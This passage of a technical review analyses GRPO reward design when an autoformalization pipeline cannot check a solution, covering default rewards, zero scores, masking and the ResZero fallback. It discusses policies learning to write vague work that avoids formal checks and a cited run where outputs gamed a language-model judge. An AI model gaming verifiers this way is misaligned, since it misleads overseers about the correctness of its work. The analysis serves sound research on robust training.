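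With GRPO, the ranking can matter more than the size of the gap. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, show this for groups with only two reward values. If a share q of the attempts earns the higher reward, the two advantages are

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}\quad\text{and}\quad-\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}$$

When a group contains only unchecked and refuted attempts, the size of the gap between their rewards does not affect the advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. In the earlier group of six refuted attempts and two vague ones that went unchecked, the vague attempts have an advantage of +1.73 whether the default reward d is 0.3 or 0.01 (ignoring the tiny constant in the denominator). Lowering d does not weaken the incentive to be vague unless d falls to the reward for a refuted attempt. The size of d matters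 in groups that also contain verified attempts, or if the designer removes the division.

### Comparison with scoring "I don't know"

Researchers have studied almost the same reward structure in question answering, where a model can abstain. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". A guess can therefore gain a point but never lose one, so abstaining is never the best choice. They propose a penalty of t/(1 − t) for wrong answers, with 0 for abstaining. Answering then raises the model's expected score only if its probability of being correct is above t.

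These rewards are equivalent to those in the payoff model with d = t and a perfect checker. Adding t/(1 − t) to all three rewards and multiplying the results by 1 − t gives 1 for a correct answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. For example, *TruthRL* (2025) trains models with rewards of +1, 0 and −1, which correspond to a default reward of 0.5.

Kalai and colleagues want the model to abstain when its confidence is low, while the designer of a formalization pipeline wants checkable work at every level of confidence. When the model abstains, the user can see from the answer "I don't know" that its confidence is low. An uncheckable solution still presents an answer as correct, so its reader gets no such warning.

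*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how these rewards affect abstention by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on factual questions. When only correct answers earned a reward, abstention disappeared and accuracy rose from 39 to 56 percent. With rewards of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, the model abstained on 54 percent of questions and its accuracy fell to 35 percent. Early in training, groups of attempts containing only wrong answers and abstentions were common, and abstention always has a positive advantage in such groups. At the smallest batch size tested, the model came to abstain on every question. Every attempt then earned the same reward, so the model stopped learning.

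Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, found a similar sensitivity in a maze task. A small neural network earned 1 for reaching the goal, a smaller reward for retreating to a safe square and 0 for failing. It almost stopped retreating when the reward for doing so was 0.1, and always retreated when it was 0.3 or more. They explain that the training signal shrinks as one behavior becomes nearly certain, which makes the collapse hard to reverse. But *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that nearly stopped answering within 10 steps and recovered after more than 6,000.

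Other results are less extreme than the payoff model predicts. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave expressions of uncertainty full reward, as it did correct answers. A model could have earned full reward by always abstaining, but with a moderate penalty for moving away from the original model, the trained model abstained mainly on questions it would otherwise have got wrong, and it kept its accuracy when required to answer. The same kind of penalty might limit avoidance in a formalization pipeline, especially if the original model writes clearly.

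Evidence also conflicts on whether changing the size of the reward gives useful control. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that tuning the reward for abstention directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and false answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, retrained models with different abstention rewards and found that the share of questions answered barely changed. The cancellation in GRPO plausibly explains the second result.

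### Would a policy learn to avoid the check?

A policy might fail to learn the link between a vague sentence and its reward, because the autoformalizer, several checks and the prover each add noise. Models also respond poorly to scoring rules they can read. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-4o abstained on 47 percent of questions when the stated confidence threshold was only 10 percent. It also cites earlier training that left models insensitive to the threshold in their prompt.

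He and colleagues attribute that insensitivity partly to the division by the standard deviation. After they removed it and stabilized the rewards, a 4-billion-parameter model raised its abstention rate from about 19 to 49 percent as the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9. Avoiding a formal check is also easier to learn than adjusting to a different threshold in each prompt, because the policy only has to repeat a behavior that gets more reward on average.

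*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) provides the closest test of the payoff model. In one of its tasks, a model decides whether a program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input that makes the program fail, which a checker then tests. If it answers "correct", it earns a fixed reward without any check, even when the program has a bug. The payoff model predicts that the model will keep reporting bugs if the average reward for trying to find one exceeds the fixed reward.

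They tested this prediction in seven conditions, which also included logic puzzles and abstention on school mathematics. No run that started above the threshold ended in collapse, which they define as giving the honest verdict in at most 20 percent of the cases that call for it. Just below the threshold, one 3-billion-parameter coding model went from identifying 66 percent of buggy programs to none.

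Some other runs that started slightly below the threshold recovered, because the model got better at the checkable task before it stopped attempting it. To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with random rewards that had the same average at the start. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, five of the runs with the checker recovered, while all nine with random rewards collapsed. Getting better at the checkable task can therefore remove a model's incentive to avoid being checked, but only if checkable attempts stay common long enough for the model to improve.

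Runs slightly above the threshold could also get worse before they improved. Learning to answer "correct" on programs without bugs made the model more likely to give that answer on buggy programs too. Rewarding reported bugs too heavily caused the opposite problem. When the average reward for trying was three times the fixed reward, the two coding models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

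These experiments used models of at most 3.8 billion parameters, and many of the results near the threshold come from a single run each. Bottman and Oblomkov also did not divide by the standard deviation. They calculate that doing so would lower the threshold for one of their models, which usually succeeded at the checkable task. On problems where a policy rarely succeeds, dividing could instead favor the unchecked option, as in the groups of wrong answers and abstentions that Gao and colleagues describe.

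In Bottman and Oblomkov's tasks the model chooses between distinct verdicts, whereas avoiding formalization would require a change of style. *Echo Chamber* (2025) shows that reinforcement learning can shift style quickly, though style might still be harder to vary than a verdict. A small model at first wrote 62 percent of its mathematics solutions in one format and 28 percent in another, but switched almost entirely to the second within the first pass through the training data. The formats were distinct and already familiar from pretraining, and the one that training favored was usually the more accurate, so the result may not extend to subtler differences in wording.

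A solution's checkability can also change separately from its correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) trained a second model to rewrite a fixed solver's solutions to be easier to verify, without reducing accuracy. Training could presumably also make the same solution harder to check.

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that the policy sometimes produces. After Gao and colleagues trained a model until it never abstained, rewarding abstention had no effect. A policy that always wrote out every step would be similarly unlikely to discover how to avoid being checked. But *Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States* (2025) notes that informal proofs routinely omit minor steps that a formal proof must justify. A policy that has learned mathematics from human writing will probably omit such steps from the start,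 so training can reinforce the omissions.

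## Scoring unchecked attempts zero or lower

The simplest default gives a verified attempt a reward of 1 and every other attempt 0, whether the pipeline refuted it or never reached a verdict. Some designs score unchecked or malformed work below work that is wrong.

The argument for zero has four premises:

1. Only an accepted proof earns a reward, so the policy gains nothing by convincing a more lenient grader.
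2. An accepted proof shows that the solution is correct.
3. Paying nothing for unchecked work pushes the policy to write solutions that the pipeline can check.
4. Withholding the reward from correct solutions that fail to formalize does little harm.

Premise 1 is true by design, and it matters because informal graders can be easy to satisfy. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors in RLVR. In one training run it describes, 94 percent of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:" because the language-model judge tended to pass responses with such openings. Under a zero default, this output would get no reward because it contains no claim to prove.

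Premise 2 fails when the translation is unfaithful. Gupta and Joshi cite a pipeline that formalizes and proves answers with a precision of 84.5 percent, so roughly 15 percent of the answers it certifies are wrong. Scoring unchecked attempts zero can magnify such mistakes. Suppose that six of eight attempts are correct but the pipeline can formalize none of them, and that it mistakenly verifies one of the two wrong attempts. The wrongly verified attempt then gets a group-relative advantage of +2.65, and the other seven, including all six correct ones, get −0.38.

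A rising reward would not reveal this problem. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives conditions under which the reward rises while correctness falls. It shows that the data available during training is generally not enough to detect the wrong responses that the verifier accepts. It proposes auditing some responses for correctness and using the results to correct the update. A designer who chooses zero therefore still needs to audit verified attempts.

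Premise 3 is consistent with the payoff model, in which the policy never gains by avoiding the check if unchecked and refuted work earn the same reward. But this scoring only helps with failures that the policy can influence. It doesn't help with gaps in Mathlib, and it can't favor clearer arguments if the pipeline formalizes only final answers.

Premise 4 is the most doubtful, because the harm depends on which correct solutions fail and how often.

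### Correct work in a group of eight

Suppose a pipeline formalizes whole solutions, and six of eight attempts at a problem are correct. It verifies four of the correct attempts, reaches no verdict on the other two, and refutes both wrong attempts. The table compares advantages under a perfect check with those under two default rewards. Verified attempts earn 1 and refuted ones earn 0 throughout.

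| Attempts | Perfect check | Default of 0 | Default of −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four correct and verified | +0.58 | +1.00 | +0.96 |
| Two correct but unchecked | +0.58 | −1.00 | −1.35 |
| Two wrong and refuted | −1.73 | −1.00 | −0.58 |

With a default reward of zero, the update pushes the policy away from the unchecked correct attempts as strongly as from the wrong ones. With a default of −0.5, it pushes the policy away from the unchecked correct attempts more than twice as strongly as from the wrong ones.

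The update still favors correct work overall, which is easiest to see without the division by the standard deviation. Under a perfect check, the six correct attempts each earn 0.25 more than the group mean, for a total of 1.5. With a default of zero, four of them earn 0.5 more than the mean and two earn 0.5 less, for a total of 1.0. The total shrinks to two thirds of its original value, and that fraction equals the share of correct attempts that the pipeline verifies minus the share of wrong attempts that it verifies. *Rate or Fate* uses the same difference in acceptance rates to predict whether noisy rewards help or hurt.

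Scoring unchecked attempts zero mostly slows learning if autoformalization fails on correct solutions at random. If failures depend on the solution method, the update also steers the policy away from valid methods that are hard to formalize.

Scoring unchecked attempts lower than refuted ones causes another problem when a group contains no verified attempts. If six attempts are refuted and earn 0, and two are unchecked and earn −0.5, the refuted attempts have an advantage of +0.58. Training then reinforces solutions that the pipeline has shown to be wrong, even if the two unchecked solutions were correct.

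### Silent groups and drift

With a default of zero, a group without a verified attempt has no effect on the policy, because all its rewards are equal. Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct and s the chance that the pipeline verifies a correct attempt. If the attempts are independent and the pipeline verifies no wrong ones, the chance that a group of eight has no verified attempt is

$$(1-ps)^8$$

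| Chance that an attempt is correct | Silent groups, perfect check | Silent groups, s = 0.8 | Silent groups, s = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 2% | 17% |
| 0.2 | 17% | 25% | 51% |
| 0.05 | 66% | 72% | 85% |

The real shares are probably higher, because attempts at the same problem tend to fail together. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between an answer checker's failures within groups of eight, although the problem's difficulty may explain part of it. When all attempts at a problem fail, they give no training signal, but at least they don't push the policy in the wrong direction. The update penalizes a valid method only when some attempts pass and others fail.

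False rejections also tend to be most common on hard problems, where correct attempts are already scarce. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that, without reference answers, rejected 49 percent of correct responses on the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6 percent on the easiest quarter. Bourigault and colleagues' formalization results show a similar pattern.

Over a training run, silent groups change what the policy learns. In the same results, Lean proved answers far more often in number theory than in calculus and analysis. A policy trained with that pipeline and a zero default would get most of its feedback from number theory, even if the training set had just as many calculus problems. It might not get worse at calculus, but it would have few chances to improve.

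Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) provide indirect evidence of this effect in *TinyV*. They trained each of two 7-billion-parameter models twice with a rule-based checker, once on questions prone to false rejections and once on questions with easily checked answers. On a benchmark of hard-to-check questions, the two models scored 5.6 and 6.8 percentage points lower after training on the easily checked questions. Results on the other three benchmarks were mixed. The two sets of questions came from different collections, so ease of checking may not explain the whole gap.

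### What training experiments found

Most research on false rejections in RLVR concerns checkers that compare a final answer with a reference answer. Xu and colleagues generated four responses to each of more than 250,000 problems. A widely used rule-based checker rejected 226,000 of the responses. Two language models regraded these, and both judged 38.5 percent of them correct. That figure is a share of rejected responses, not of correct ones. The researchers reviewed 200 of the responses that both models judged correct and found one mistake. The most common causes of false rejections were answers that contained words, differences in formatting, and differences in notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality.

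They then measured the effect on training. Early in a GRPO run, the rule-based checker found no correct attempt in 50 percent of groups, while the language models found none in 35 percent. About 15 percent of the groups therefore gave no training signal only because the checker rejected correct attempts.

To recover this signal, Xu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, TinyV, to reconsider answers that the rule-based checker had rejected. Policies trained with TinyV averaged 54.5 and 60.0 percent across four benchmarks, compared with 51.8 and 57.2 percent for those trained with the rule-based checker alone. Most of the improvement came from the hard-to-check benchmark, where scores rose by 10.0 and 6.4 points, compared with average gains of 0.2 and 1.6 points across the other three. The rule-based checker graded those three benchmarks, which could have hidden some improvement.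 But the researchers had chosen training questions known to produce false rejections, so the benefit on an ordinary dataset could be smaller.

Other experiments suggest that training can tolerate a fair amount of error. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write short programs while corrupting the rewards of whole groups. The average reward on validation problems stayed within 1 percentage point of the uncorrupted run at error rates up to 20 percent, and within about 2 points at 30 percent, though they caution that the confidence intervals allow for larger losses. Errors on individual attempts appear to do more damage. According to Gupta and Joshi, the same research found that flipping the rewards of 10 percent of individual attempts lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

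Some evidence also suggests that false rejections do less harm than false acceptances, which supports choosing zero. Gupta and Joshi summarize code-generation experiments by Rad and colleagues that fixed the difference between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong work at 0.3. The policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 without errors. These errors were random, though, so the policy could not learn to trigger or avoid them.

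The reasons why false rejections hurt should carry over to autoformalization, because silent groups and misdirected updates follow from the advantage formula whatever the checker is. The size of the effect may not carry over, for several reasons:

- **Error rates can be much higher.** *LeanSide* and the main pipeline that Bourigault and colleagues tested both failed a large share of correct work.
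- **The policy may be unable to adapt.** It can learn to write an interval in the notation that an answer checker accepts, but some correct arguments have no version that a given pipeline can formalize.
- **False acceptances are also more common.** Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based answer checkers in mathematics have a precision of at least 99 percent, well above the 84.5 percent of the pipeline that formalizes answers.
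- **There may be no reference answer.** TinyV compares a rejected answer with a known one. Many autoformalization pipelines exist precisely because no answer key is available.

If a pipeline verified a third of correct attempts and 3 percent of wrong ones, the two acceptance rates would differ by about 0.3, as in the code-generation experiments. Those results suggest that training would still improve the policy, but much less than it would with accurate rewards. Few studies directly test a default reward of zero when formalization fails. *JURY-RL* includes a zero-reward arm, and PRoSFI, which rewards formally checked reasoning steps, includes an arm that uses Lean directly.

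### Penalizing malformed output

Several systems for logical reasoning score malformed output below well-formed but wrong reasoning. Unlike in an autoformalization pipeline, the policy in these systems writes the formal part itself.

*Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang and colleagues) describes PROOF-R1, which works on problems whose premises are already in formal logic. For each step, a solver checks whether the stated premises could be true while the conclusion is false. If they could not, the conclusion follows. *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents FLV-RL, in which the policy alternates between prose and code that calls symbolic tools, and reads the results before continuing. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (Ali, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SPRING, in which the policy translates a puzzle's clues and its own deductions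 into constraints for a solver. In *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the policy considers separately whether a statement is true, false or unknown, and writes Lean proofs to support a conclusion of true or false.

| System and unit | Malformed | Well-formed but wrong | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROOF-R1, each step | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| FLV-RL, each response | −8 or −6 | About −2 | About +4 |
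| SPRING, each response | 0.60 to 0.70 with a right answer, at most 0.10 with a wrong one | Up to 0.60 | Up to 1.55 |
| VeriLogic, each line of argument | 0 | Credit only for consistency | Credit for verdict, consistency and any required proof |

PROOF-R1 also gives 0.3 to a step whose conclusion follows but which misapplies its stated rule or makes no real progress. The formula gives 0.1 to any other well-formed step, so a step the solver could not decide would earn the same as an invalid one.

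FLV-RL has the harshest penalties, but they do not apply to failed proofs. It gives −8 for timeouts, repetitive text, more than six tool calls or several end markers, and −6 for problems such as a missing answer. The published numbers are inconsistent. The totals of −8 and −6 fit a correctness weight of 5, but the stated weight is 3, and a formula in the main text gives −9 and −3. Every version ranks malformed output below a well-formed wrong answer. The reward depends on the final answer and the format, so it does not change if a solver disproves a step. A timeout is a borderline case, since a correct but difficult constraint could also cause one.

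In GRPO, a large penalty on one response can weaken the penalty on other wrong answers in the same group. Suppose three of eight responses score +4 and five score −2. The wrong answers then have an advantage of −0.77. If one of the five scores −8 instead, the advantage of the other four shrinks to −0.38, because the extreme score lowers the mean and raises the standard deviation. If the other seven answers are all wrong, their advantage becomes positive and training reinforces them. PROOF-R1 largely avoids this in its step scores. It subtracts a running average for the step's logical rule and does not divide by the standard deviation, so the gap of 0.1 between malformed and invalid steps stays small.

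SPRING penalizes malformed output much less. A response that does not parse loses 0.15 and the rewards for its reasoning, but a right answer still earns 0.60. A wrong answer with well-formed reasoning can earn at most the same amount, assuming each component of the reward is at most 1. VeriLogic gives an unparseable line of argument no credit of its own and excludes its text from the update based on that score, but the response as a whole still loses its formatting reward. Chen and colleagues distinguish a failed proof from a disproof. If the policy correctly concludes that a statement is true but its Lean proof fails, it keeps the credit for the verdict and loses the credit for the proof.

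All four systems improved on their starting models, but none of the studies isolates the effect of ranking malformed output last. On the hard problems in the ProverQA benchmark, PROOF-R1 raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 44.9 percent, versus 40.0 percent for the best alternative. Removing the formal step scores lowered accuracy to 37.9 percent and cut the share of solver-confirmed steps from 58.7 to 40.2 percent. With the stronger model Qwen3-8B, accuracy was already above 90 percent, and the main benefit was more valid steps. These results support rewarding valid steps, but Zhang and colleagues did not vary the score for malformed ones.

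The reward's contribution is even less clear in the other two systems that use harsh or zero scores. For FLV-RL, supervised training on worked examples raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average from 30.0 to 49.8 percent, and reinforcement learning added only 2.1 points. In a VeriLogic ablation with Qwen3-8B, ordinary GRPO reached 92.7 percent accuracy and random rewards reached 91.9 percent. Adding the scores for each line of argument raised accuracy to 93.7 percent.

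SPRING offers the best evidence for premise 3, that rewarding only checked work leads a policy to write checkable work. It gives its largest reasoning reward for deductions that the solver confirms and that add new information. Ali and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on logic-grid puzzles with and without parts of this reward, and measured the share of the model's formal steps that parsed.

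| Reward | Steps that parsed, solved puzzles | Steps that parsed, failed puzzles | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 98% | 99% | 73.7% |
| No reward for new deductions | 92% | 76% | 61.4% |
| Also no penalty for contradictions | 69% | 61% | 66.1% |

The policy wrote parseable steps most often when they could earn reward. SPRING penalizes contradictions only in steps that parse, so a policy could avoid the penalty by making a doubtful step unparseable. The table shows no sign of this, since fewer steps parsed after the researchers removed the penalty.

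Penalizing malformed output is fairer in these systems than in an autoformalization pipeline, because the policy makes the syntax errors itself and can learn to avoid them. In an autoformalization pipeline, the policy writes English and another model may make the syntax error, so the same penalty could fall on a clear and correct solution. The designers of these systems also remove some causes of failure in advance. Cao and colleagues first train the policy on about 14,000 examples of the required format, and Chen and colleagues keep only problems whose translations pass Lean's checks. These systems also have answer keys, so SPRING can reward a right answer inside an unparseable response without needing the solver to recognize it.

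Requiring too much formalization can hurt even a policy that writes its own formal steps. Cao and colleagues first built training examples in which every step had to end in a formal verdict. Models trained on them stopped doing simple arithmetic directly and used a solver to confirm sums, and their mathematics scores fell. One problem was to find the smallest positive cube that is the sum of three consecutive integers. The answer is 27, or 8 + 9 + 10, but the model wrote a complicated and incorrect set of constraints, ignored the solver's negative result and answered 81, which is not a cube. The researchers then let the model calculate directly and use formal checks only where they helped. This substantially improved its mathematics scores and preserved its performance on logic.

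## Withholding the reward or redistributing it within the group

A designer who doesn't want to choose a reward value for an unchecked attempt can instead leave the attempt out of the update, or set its reward by comparing its answer with the other answers in the group.

### Masking

*Masking* leaves an attempt out of the update, so that training neither rewards nor penalizes it. In GRPO, this means setting the attempt's advantage to zero. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares two versions. Masking before normalization excludes the masked attempts from the group's mean and standard deviation. Masking after normalization includes them in that calculation with a reward of 0, then sets only their own advantages to zero.

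The table applies both versions to the earlier group of eight attempts. In that group, the pipeline verifies four correct attempts, reaches no verdict on two more and refutes two wrong ones.

| Attempts | Default of 0 | Masked before normalization | Masked after normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four correct and verified | +1.00 | +0.71 | +1.00 |
| Two correct but unchecked | −1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Two wrong and refuted | −1.00 | −1.41 | −1.00 |

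Both versions remove the false penalty on the two unchecked attempts. Masking before normalization also brings the other advantages closer to their values under a perfect check, which are +0.58 and −1.73.

The drawback is that wrong attempts can also avoid a penalty. If one of the two wrong attempts had been too vague to formalize, masking before normalization would have given it an advantage of 0 instead of −1.41. Still, masking does not directly reinforce such an attempt, whereas a positive default reward can. In the earlier group of six refuted attempts and two vague ones, a default of 0.3 gave the vague attempts an advantage of +1.73. With masking before normalization, the six remaining rewards are equal, so the group has no effect on training.

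An attempt with exactly average reward also gets an advantage of zero. Masking before normalization therefore acts like a default reward equal to the mean of the checked attempts, which varies from group to group. Going unchecked helps an attempt that is less likely to pass than the others in its group, and hurts one that is more likely to pass.

Masking can still make unchecked attempts more common. Suppose the pipeline verifies one attempt, refutes five and masks two that it could not check. The update lowers the probability of refuted attempts, and some of that probability can go to unchecked ones. In a simple softmax model with one adjustable score for each of the three outcomes, an update that raises the verified share from 12.5 to about 25 percent also raises the unchecked share from 25 to 30 percent. When verified attempts outnumber refuted ones, the unchecked share falls instead.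 As in the payoff model, the risk is greatest on problems that the policy usually gets wrong.

### What masking optimizes

Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) derive the objective behind this behavior in *EasyPPO*. They study responses cut off by a length limit, which many training pipelines mask. They use proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a second network, the critic, to predict the average reward that GRPO estimates from a group.

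Let R be the reward and C the event that a response finishes. If both the policy and the critic ignore unfinished responses, and the critic's predictions are accurate, the expected update follows the gradient of E[R | C], the average reward among finished responses. Nothing in this objective favors finishing. If the critic learns from all responses and only the policy ignores the unfinished ones, the expected update becomes

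$$\nabla \mathbb{E}[R\mid C]+\big(\mathbb{E}[R\mid C]-\mathbb{E}[R]\big)\,\nabla\log P(C)$$

The second term pushes the policy toward finishing whenever finished responses earn more than the overall average. Masking before normalization gives the first case, and masking after normalization gives the second.

The same derivation applies if C is the event that the pipeline reaches a verdict. Suppose half of a policy's attempts are correct and every attempt gets a verdict, so the average reward among checked attempts is 0.5. If 80 percent of the wrong attempts then become too vague to check, 50 correct and 10 wrong attempts out of every 100 still get a verdict. The average rises to 0.83, although the policy solves no more problems.

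Zhou and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained a 9-billion-parameter model on coding problems. When they masked unfinished responses for both networks, the reward among finished responses rose while the share of unfinished responses approached 100 percent. Masking them only for the policy gave a higher overall reward, but training still had a sudden drop near step 160.

The *Skywork* experiments show the same difference within GRPO. When unfinished responses were masked before normalization, a 7-billion-parameter model left more responses unfinished and its training accuracy fell, although accuracy among finished responses kept rising. Training accuracy rose when unfinished responses were masked after normalization or not masked at all. The Skywork developers chose to penalize unfinished responses because this shortened the responses and did not prevent later improvement with a higher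 length limit.

Results elsewhere are mixed. *DAPO* (2025), which introduced a widely used variant of GRPO, argues that penalizing length can punish sound reasoning and reports that masking stabilized training and improved accuracy. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compared training with and without masking at each stage and found that the final stage, with a limit of 32,000 tokens, worked better without it. *VL Norm* (2025) found that masking produced the longest responses of the variants it compared on a number-puzzle task, probably because overlong responses no longer incurred a penalty. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of reinforcement learning techniques, also observed longer responses with masking at a limit of 20,000 tokens. It found masking useful mainly on tasks that need short or medium-length reasoning.

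These experiments are only an analogy for failed formalization. A policy can easily learn to write longer responses, but it may have more trouble discovering how to write in ways that defeat an autoformalizer. Masking also protects more good work in a formalization pipeline, because an unchecked attempt can be complete and correct, while an unfinished response usually lacks an answer.

### When masking removes too much

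Masking also reduces the training signal. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a run in which many good responses hit the length limit. Masking them left too few attempts per group to compare, and the reward stopped improving. The remedy was to raise the limit so those responses could finish.

In the earlier example, formalization fails for 20 percent of correct attempts and 50 percent of wrong ones. If half of the attempts are correct and the pipeline judges every formalized attempt accurately, it verifies 40 percent of all attempts, refutes 25 percent and leaves 35 percent unchecked. With a default reward of zero, a group of eight gives no signal only if all or none of its attempts are verified, which happens about 2 percent of the time. If unchecked attempts are masked before normalization, a group needs at least one verified and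 one refuted attempt to give a signal, and about 12 percent of groups don't have both.

In a pipeline that never tries to refute anything, masking before normalization removes the signal, because only verified attempts remain and they all earn 1, which makes their advantages zero. Masking after normalization would still reinforce verified attempts, but no attempt would get a negative advantage.

### One verdict for the whole group

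*JURY-RL*, by Chen and colleagues, avoids judging attempts one at a time. For each problem, the policy writes eight solutions and a program extracts their final answers. The most common answer, the plurality, becomes the proposal, even if fewer than half of the attempts support it. The Lean pipeline then checks that single answer. If it finds a proof, every attempt that gave the answer earns 1 and the others earn 0. If it doesn't, all eight attempts receive a fallback reward. With â as the proposed answer and δ as 1 for a proof and 0 otherwise, the reward is

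$$r_i=\delta\cdot\mathbf{1}[a_i=\hat a]+(1-\delta)\cdot r_i^{\text{fallback}}$$

where the bold 1 equals 1 if attempt *i* gave the proposed answer and 0 if it did not.

Under this design, a single attempt can do little to avoid the check. The autoformalizer does not take the solution as input, so a vague argument cannot prevent a verdict. Two attempts with the same answer earn the same reward however they are written, so training cannot favor the vaguer one. An attempt can affect the check only through its answer, by tipping a close vote or by stating the answer in a form that the autoformalizer handles badly. The drawback is that the reward does not check the reasoning.

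The verdict covers the whole group, so a fallback of zero makes all eight rewards equal and has the same effect as masking. A group-wide verdict also prevents the serious damage that unverified answers cause in other designs, where they count against correct attempts in a mixed group.

The time the check adds is also relatively manageable. Training takes about 100 seconds per step without a verifier. Lean initially adds about 200 seconds for a batch of 128 problems, and a 72-billion-parameter language-model judge would add about 80. The extra time falls as more stored verdicts are reused.

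Chen and colleagues compared the accuracy of the two graders on their training problems. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that the grader accepts.

| Grader | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Lean pipeline | 84.5% | 88.0% |
| Language-model judge | 75.9% | 96.1% |

If half of the proposed answers were right, these figures would mean that the Lean pipeline accepts about 16 percent of wrong answers and the judge about 31 percent. The difference between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers would then be 0.72 for Lean and 0.66 for the judge. Lean's advantage on this measure is smaller than the guarantees of a proof kernel might suggest, because a wrong answer can still pass if its translation is unfaithful.

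Recall mattered less than expected, at least in this design. Allowing fewer proof attempts sharply lowers recall, and so rejects more correct solutions, but leaves precision near 85 percent. Policies trained with different numbers of attempts still reached similar accuracy.

### The ResZero fallback

Chen and colleagues' fallback, *ResZero* (for "residual-zero"), penalizes the unverified plurality and distributes rewards among the remaining, or residual, answers. Let α be the share of the group that gave the plurality answer. For each residual attempt *i*, let zᵢ be the share of the other residual attempts that gave the same answer as *i*, and let z̄ be the mean of these values. The rewards are

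$$r_i=\begin{cases}\alpha(z_i-\bar z)+c\alpha^2 & \text{for a residual attempt}\\ -c\alpha+c\alpha^2 & \text{for a plurality attempt}\end{cases}$$

where c sets the strength of the penalty. The term cα² makes the rewards sum to zero. The differences zᵢ − z̄ cancel over the residual attempts, and the penalty of cα falls on αG attempts, for a total of −cα²G. Adding cα² to each of the G rewards balances it exactly.

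Suppose that five attempts answer A, two answer B and one answers C, and that Lean cannot verify A. Then α is 0.625. Each B attempt shares its answer with one of the two other residual attempts, so its z is 0.5. The C attempt has a z of 0, and the mean is one third. Chen and colleagues set c to 0.01 in their experiments, which gives these rewards:

| Answer | Attempts | ResZero reward | Advantage in GRPO |
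|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −0.002 | −0.03 |
| B | 2 | +0.108 | +1.20 |
| C | 1 | −0.204 | −2.26 |

The update has little effect on A. It mainly reinforces B, the runner-up, and pushes the policy away from C. This happens whether A was wrong or A was right and only its formalization failed, and it would happen even if C were the right answer.

The factor α is meant to strengthen the correction when a larger majority supports an unverified answer. But α multiplies every reward in the group, so it cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The plurality's remaining penalty is proportional to c(1 − α), which shrinks as the majority grows. If all eight attempts agree, every reward is zero and ResZero has no effect, even though the policy is most confident in this case.

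Even a small c can also produce a large penalty. If five attempts answer A and three answer B, the residual attempts have equal support and zᵢ − z̄ is 0. The group then has only two reward values, and GRPO cancels c as well. Each A attempt gets an advantage of −0.77 and each B attempt +1.29, for any positive c. The same happens if the three residual attempts give three different answers, so unrelated guesses can receive strong reinforcement.

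### How often ResZero penalizes a right answer

The figures that Chen and colleagues report for one 7-billion-parameter model allow a rough estimate. The plurality answer was right in 50.9 percent of groups at the start of training and 67.9 percent at the last checkpoint. With a recall of 88.0 percent, the pipeline fails to verify about 12 percent of those answers. That is about 6 percent of all groups at the start and 8 percent at the end. (The same recall and precision also reproduce the reported share of groups with a verified answer at both checkpoints, so the estimate is at least consistent with the training data.)

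Because fewer groups need the fallback as the policy improves, right answers make up a growing part of those that do.

| Groups that received ResZero | Start of training | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality answer was right | About 13% | About 28% |
| Plurality was wrong, but another attempt was right | At most 16% | At most 18% |
| No attempt was right | At least 71% | At least 54% |

ResZero could promote a right answer only in the middle-row groups, and only if that answer had enough support. By the end of training, these groups appear to be less common than those in which ResZero penalizes a right answer. In most groups, it moves probability from one wrong answer to another.

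The stored verdicts could make some of these mistakes persist. If Mathlib lacks a concept that a problem needs, the right answer will fail whenever it wins the vote, and each failure will push the policy toward an alternative. Chen and colleagues argue that the corrections are damped and leave the policy with a balanced mixture of answers, but on such a problem that mixture is worse than the right answer the policy already had.

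Chen and colleagues tried verifying the two or three most common answers before using the fallback, but accuracy on their validation problems stayed at about 72 percent. This fits the estimate above, since groups whose most common answer was wrong rarely contained a right one.

### Comparing the fallbacks

Chen and colleagues trained three models on 7,500 competition problems without using the answer key, and varied only the reward for groups in which Lean verified nothing. They tried zero reward, ResZero, rewarding a randomly chosen answer, and rewarding the plurality answer. The table gives average scores over nine benchmarks, five of them in mathematics, and includes a model trained with the answer key for comparison.

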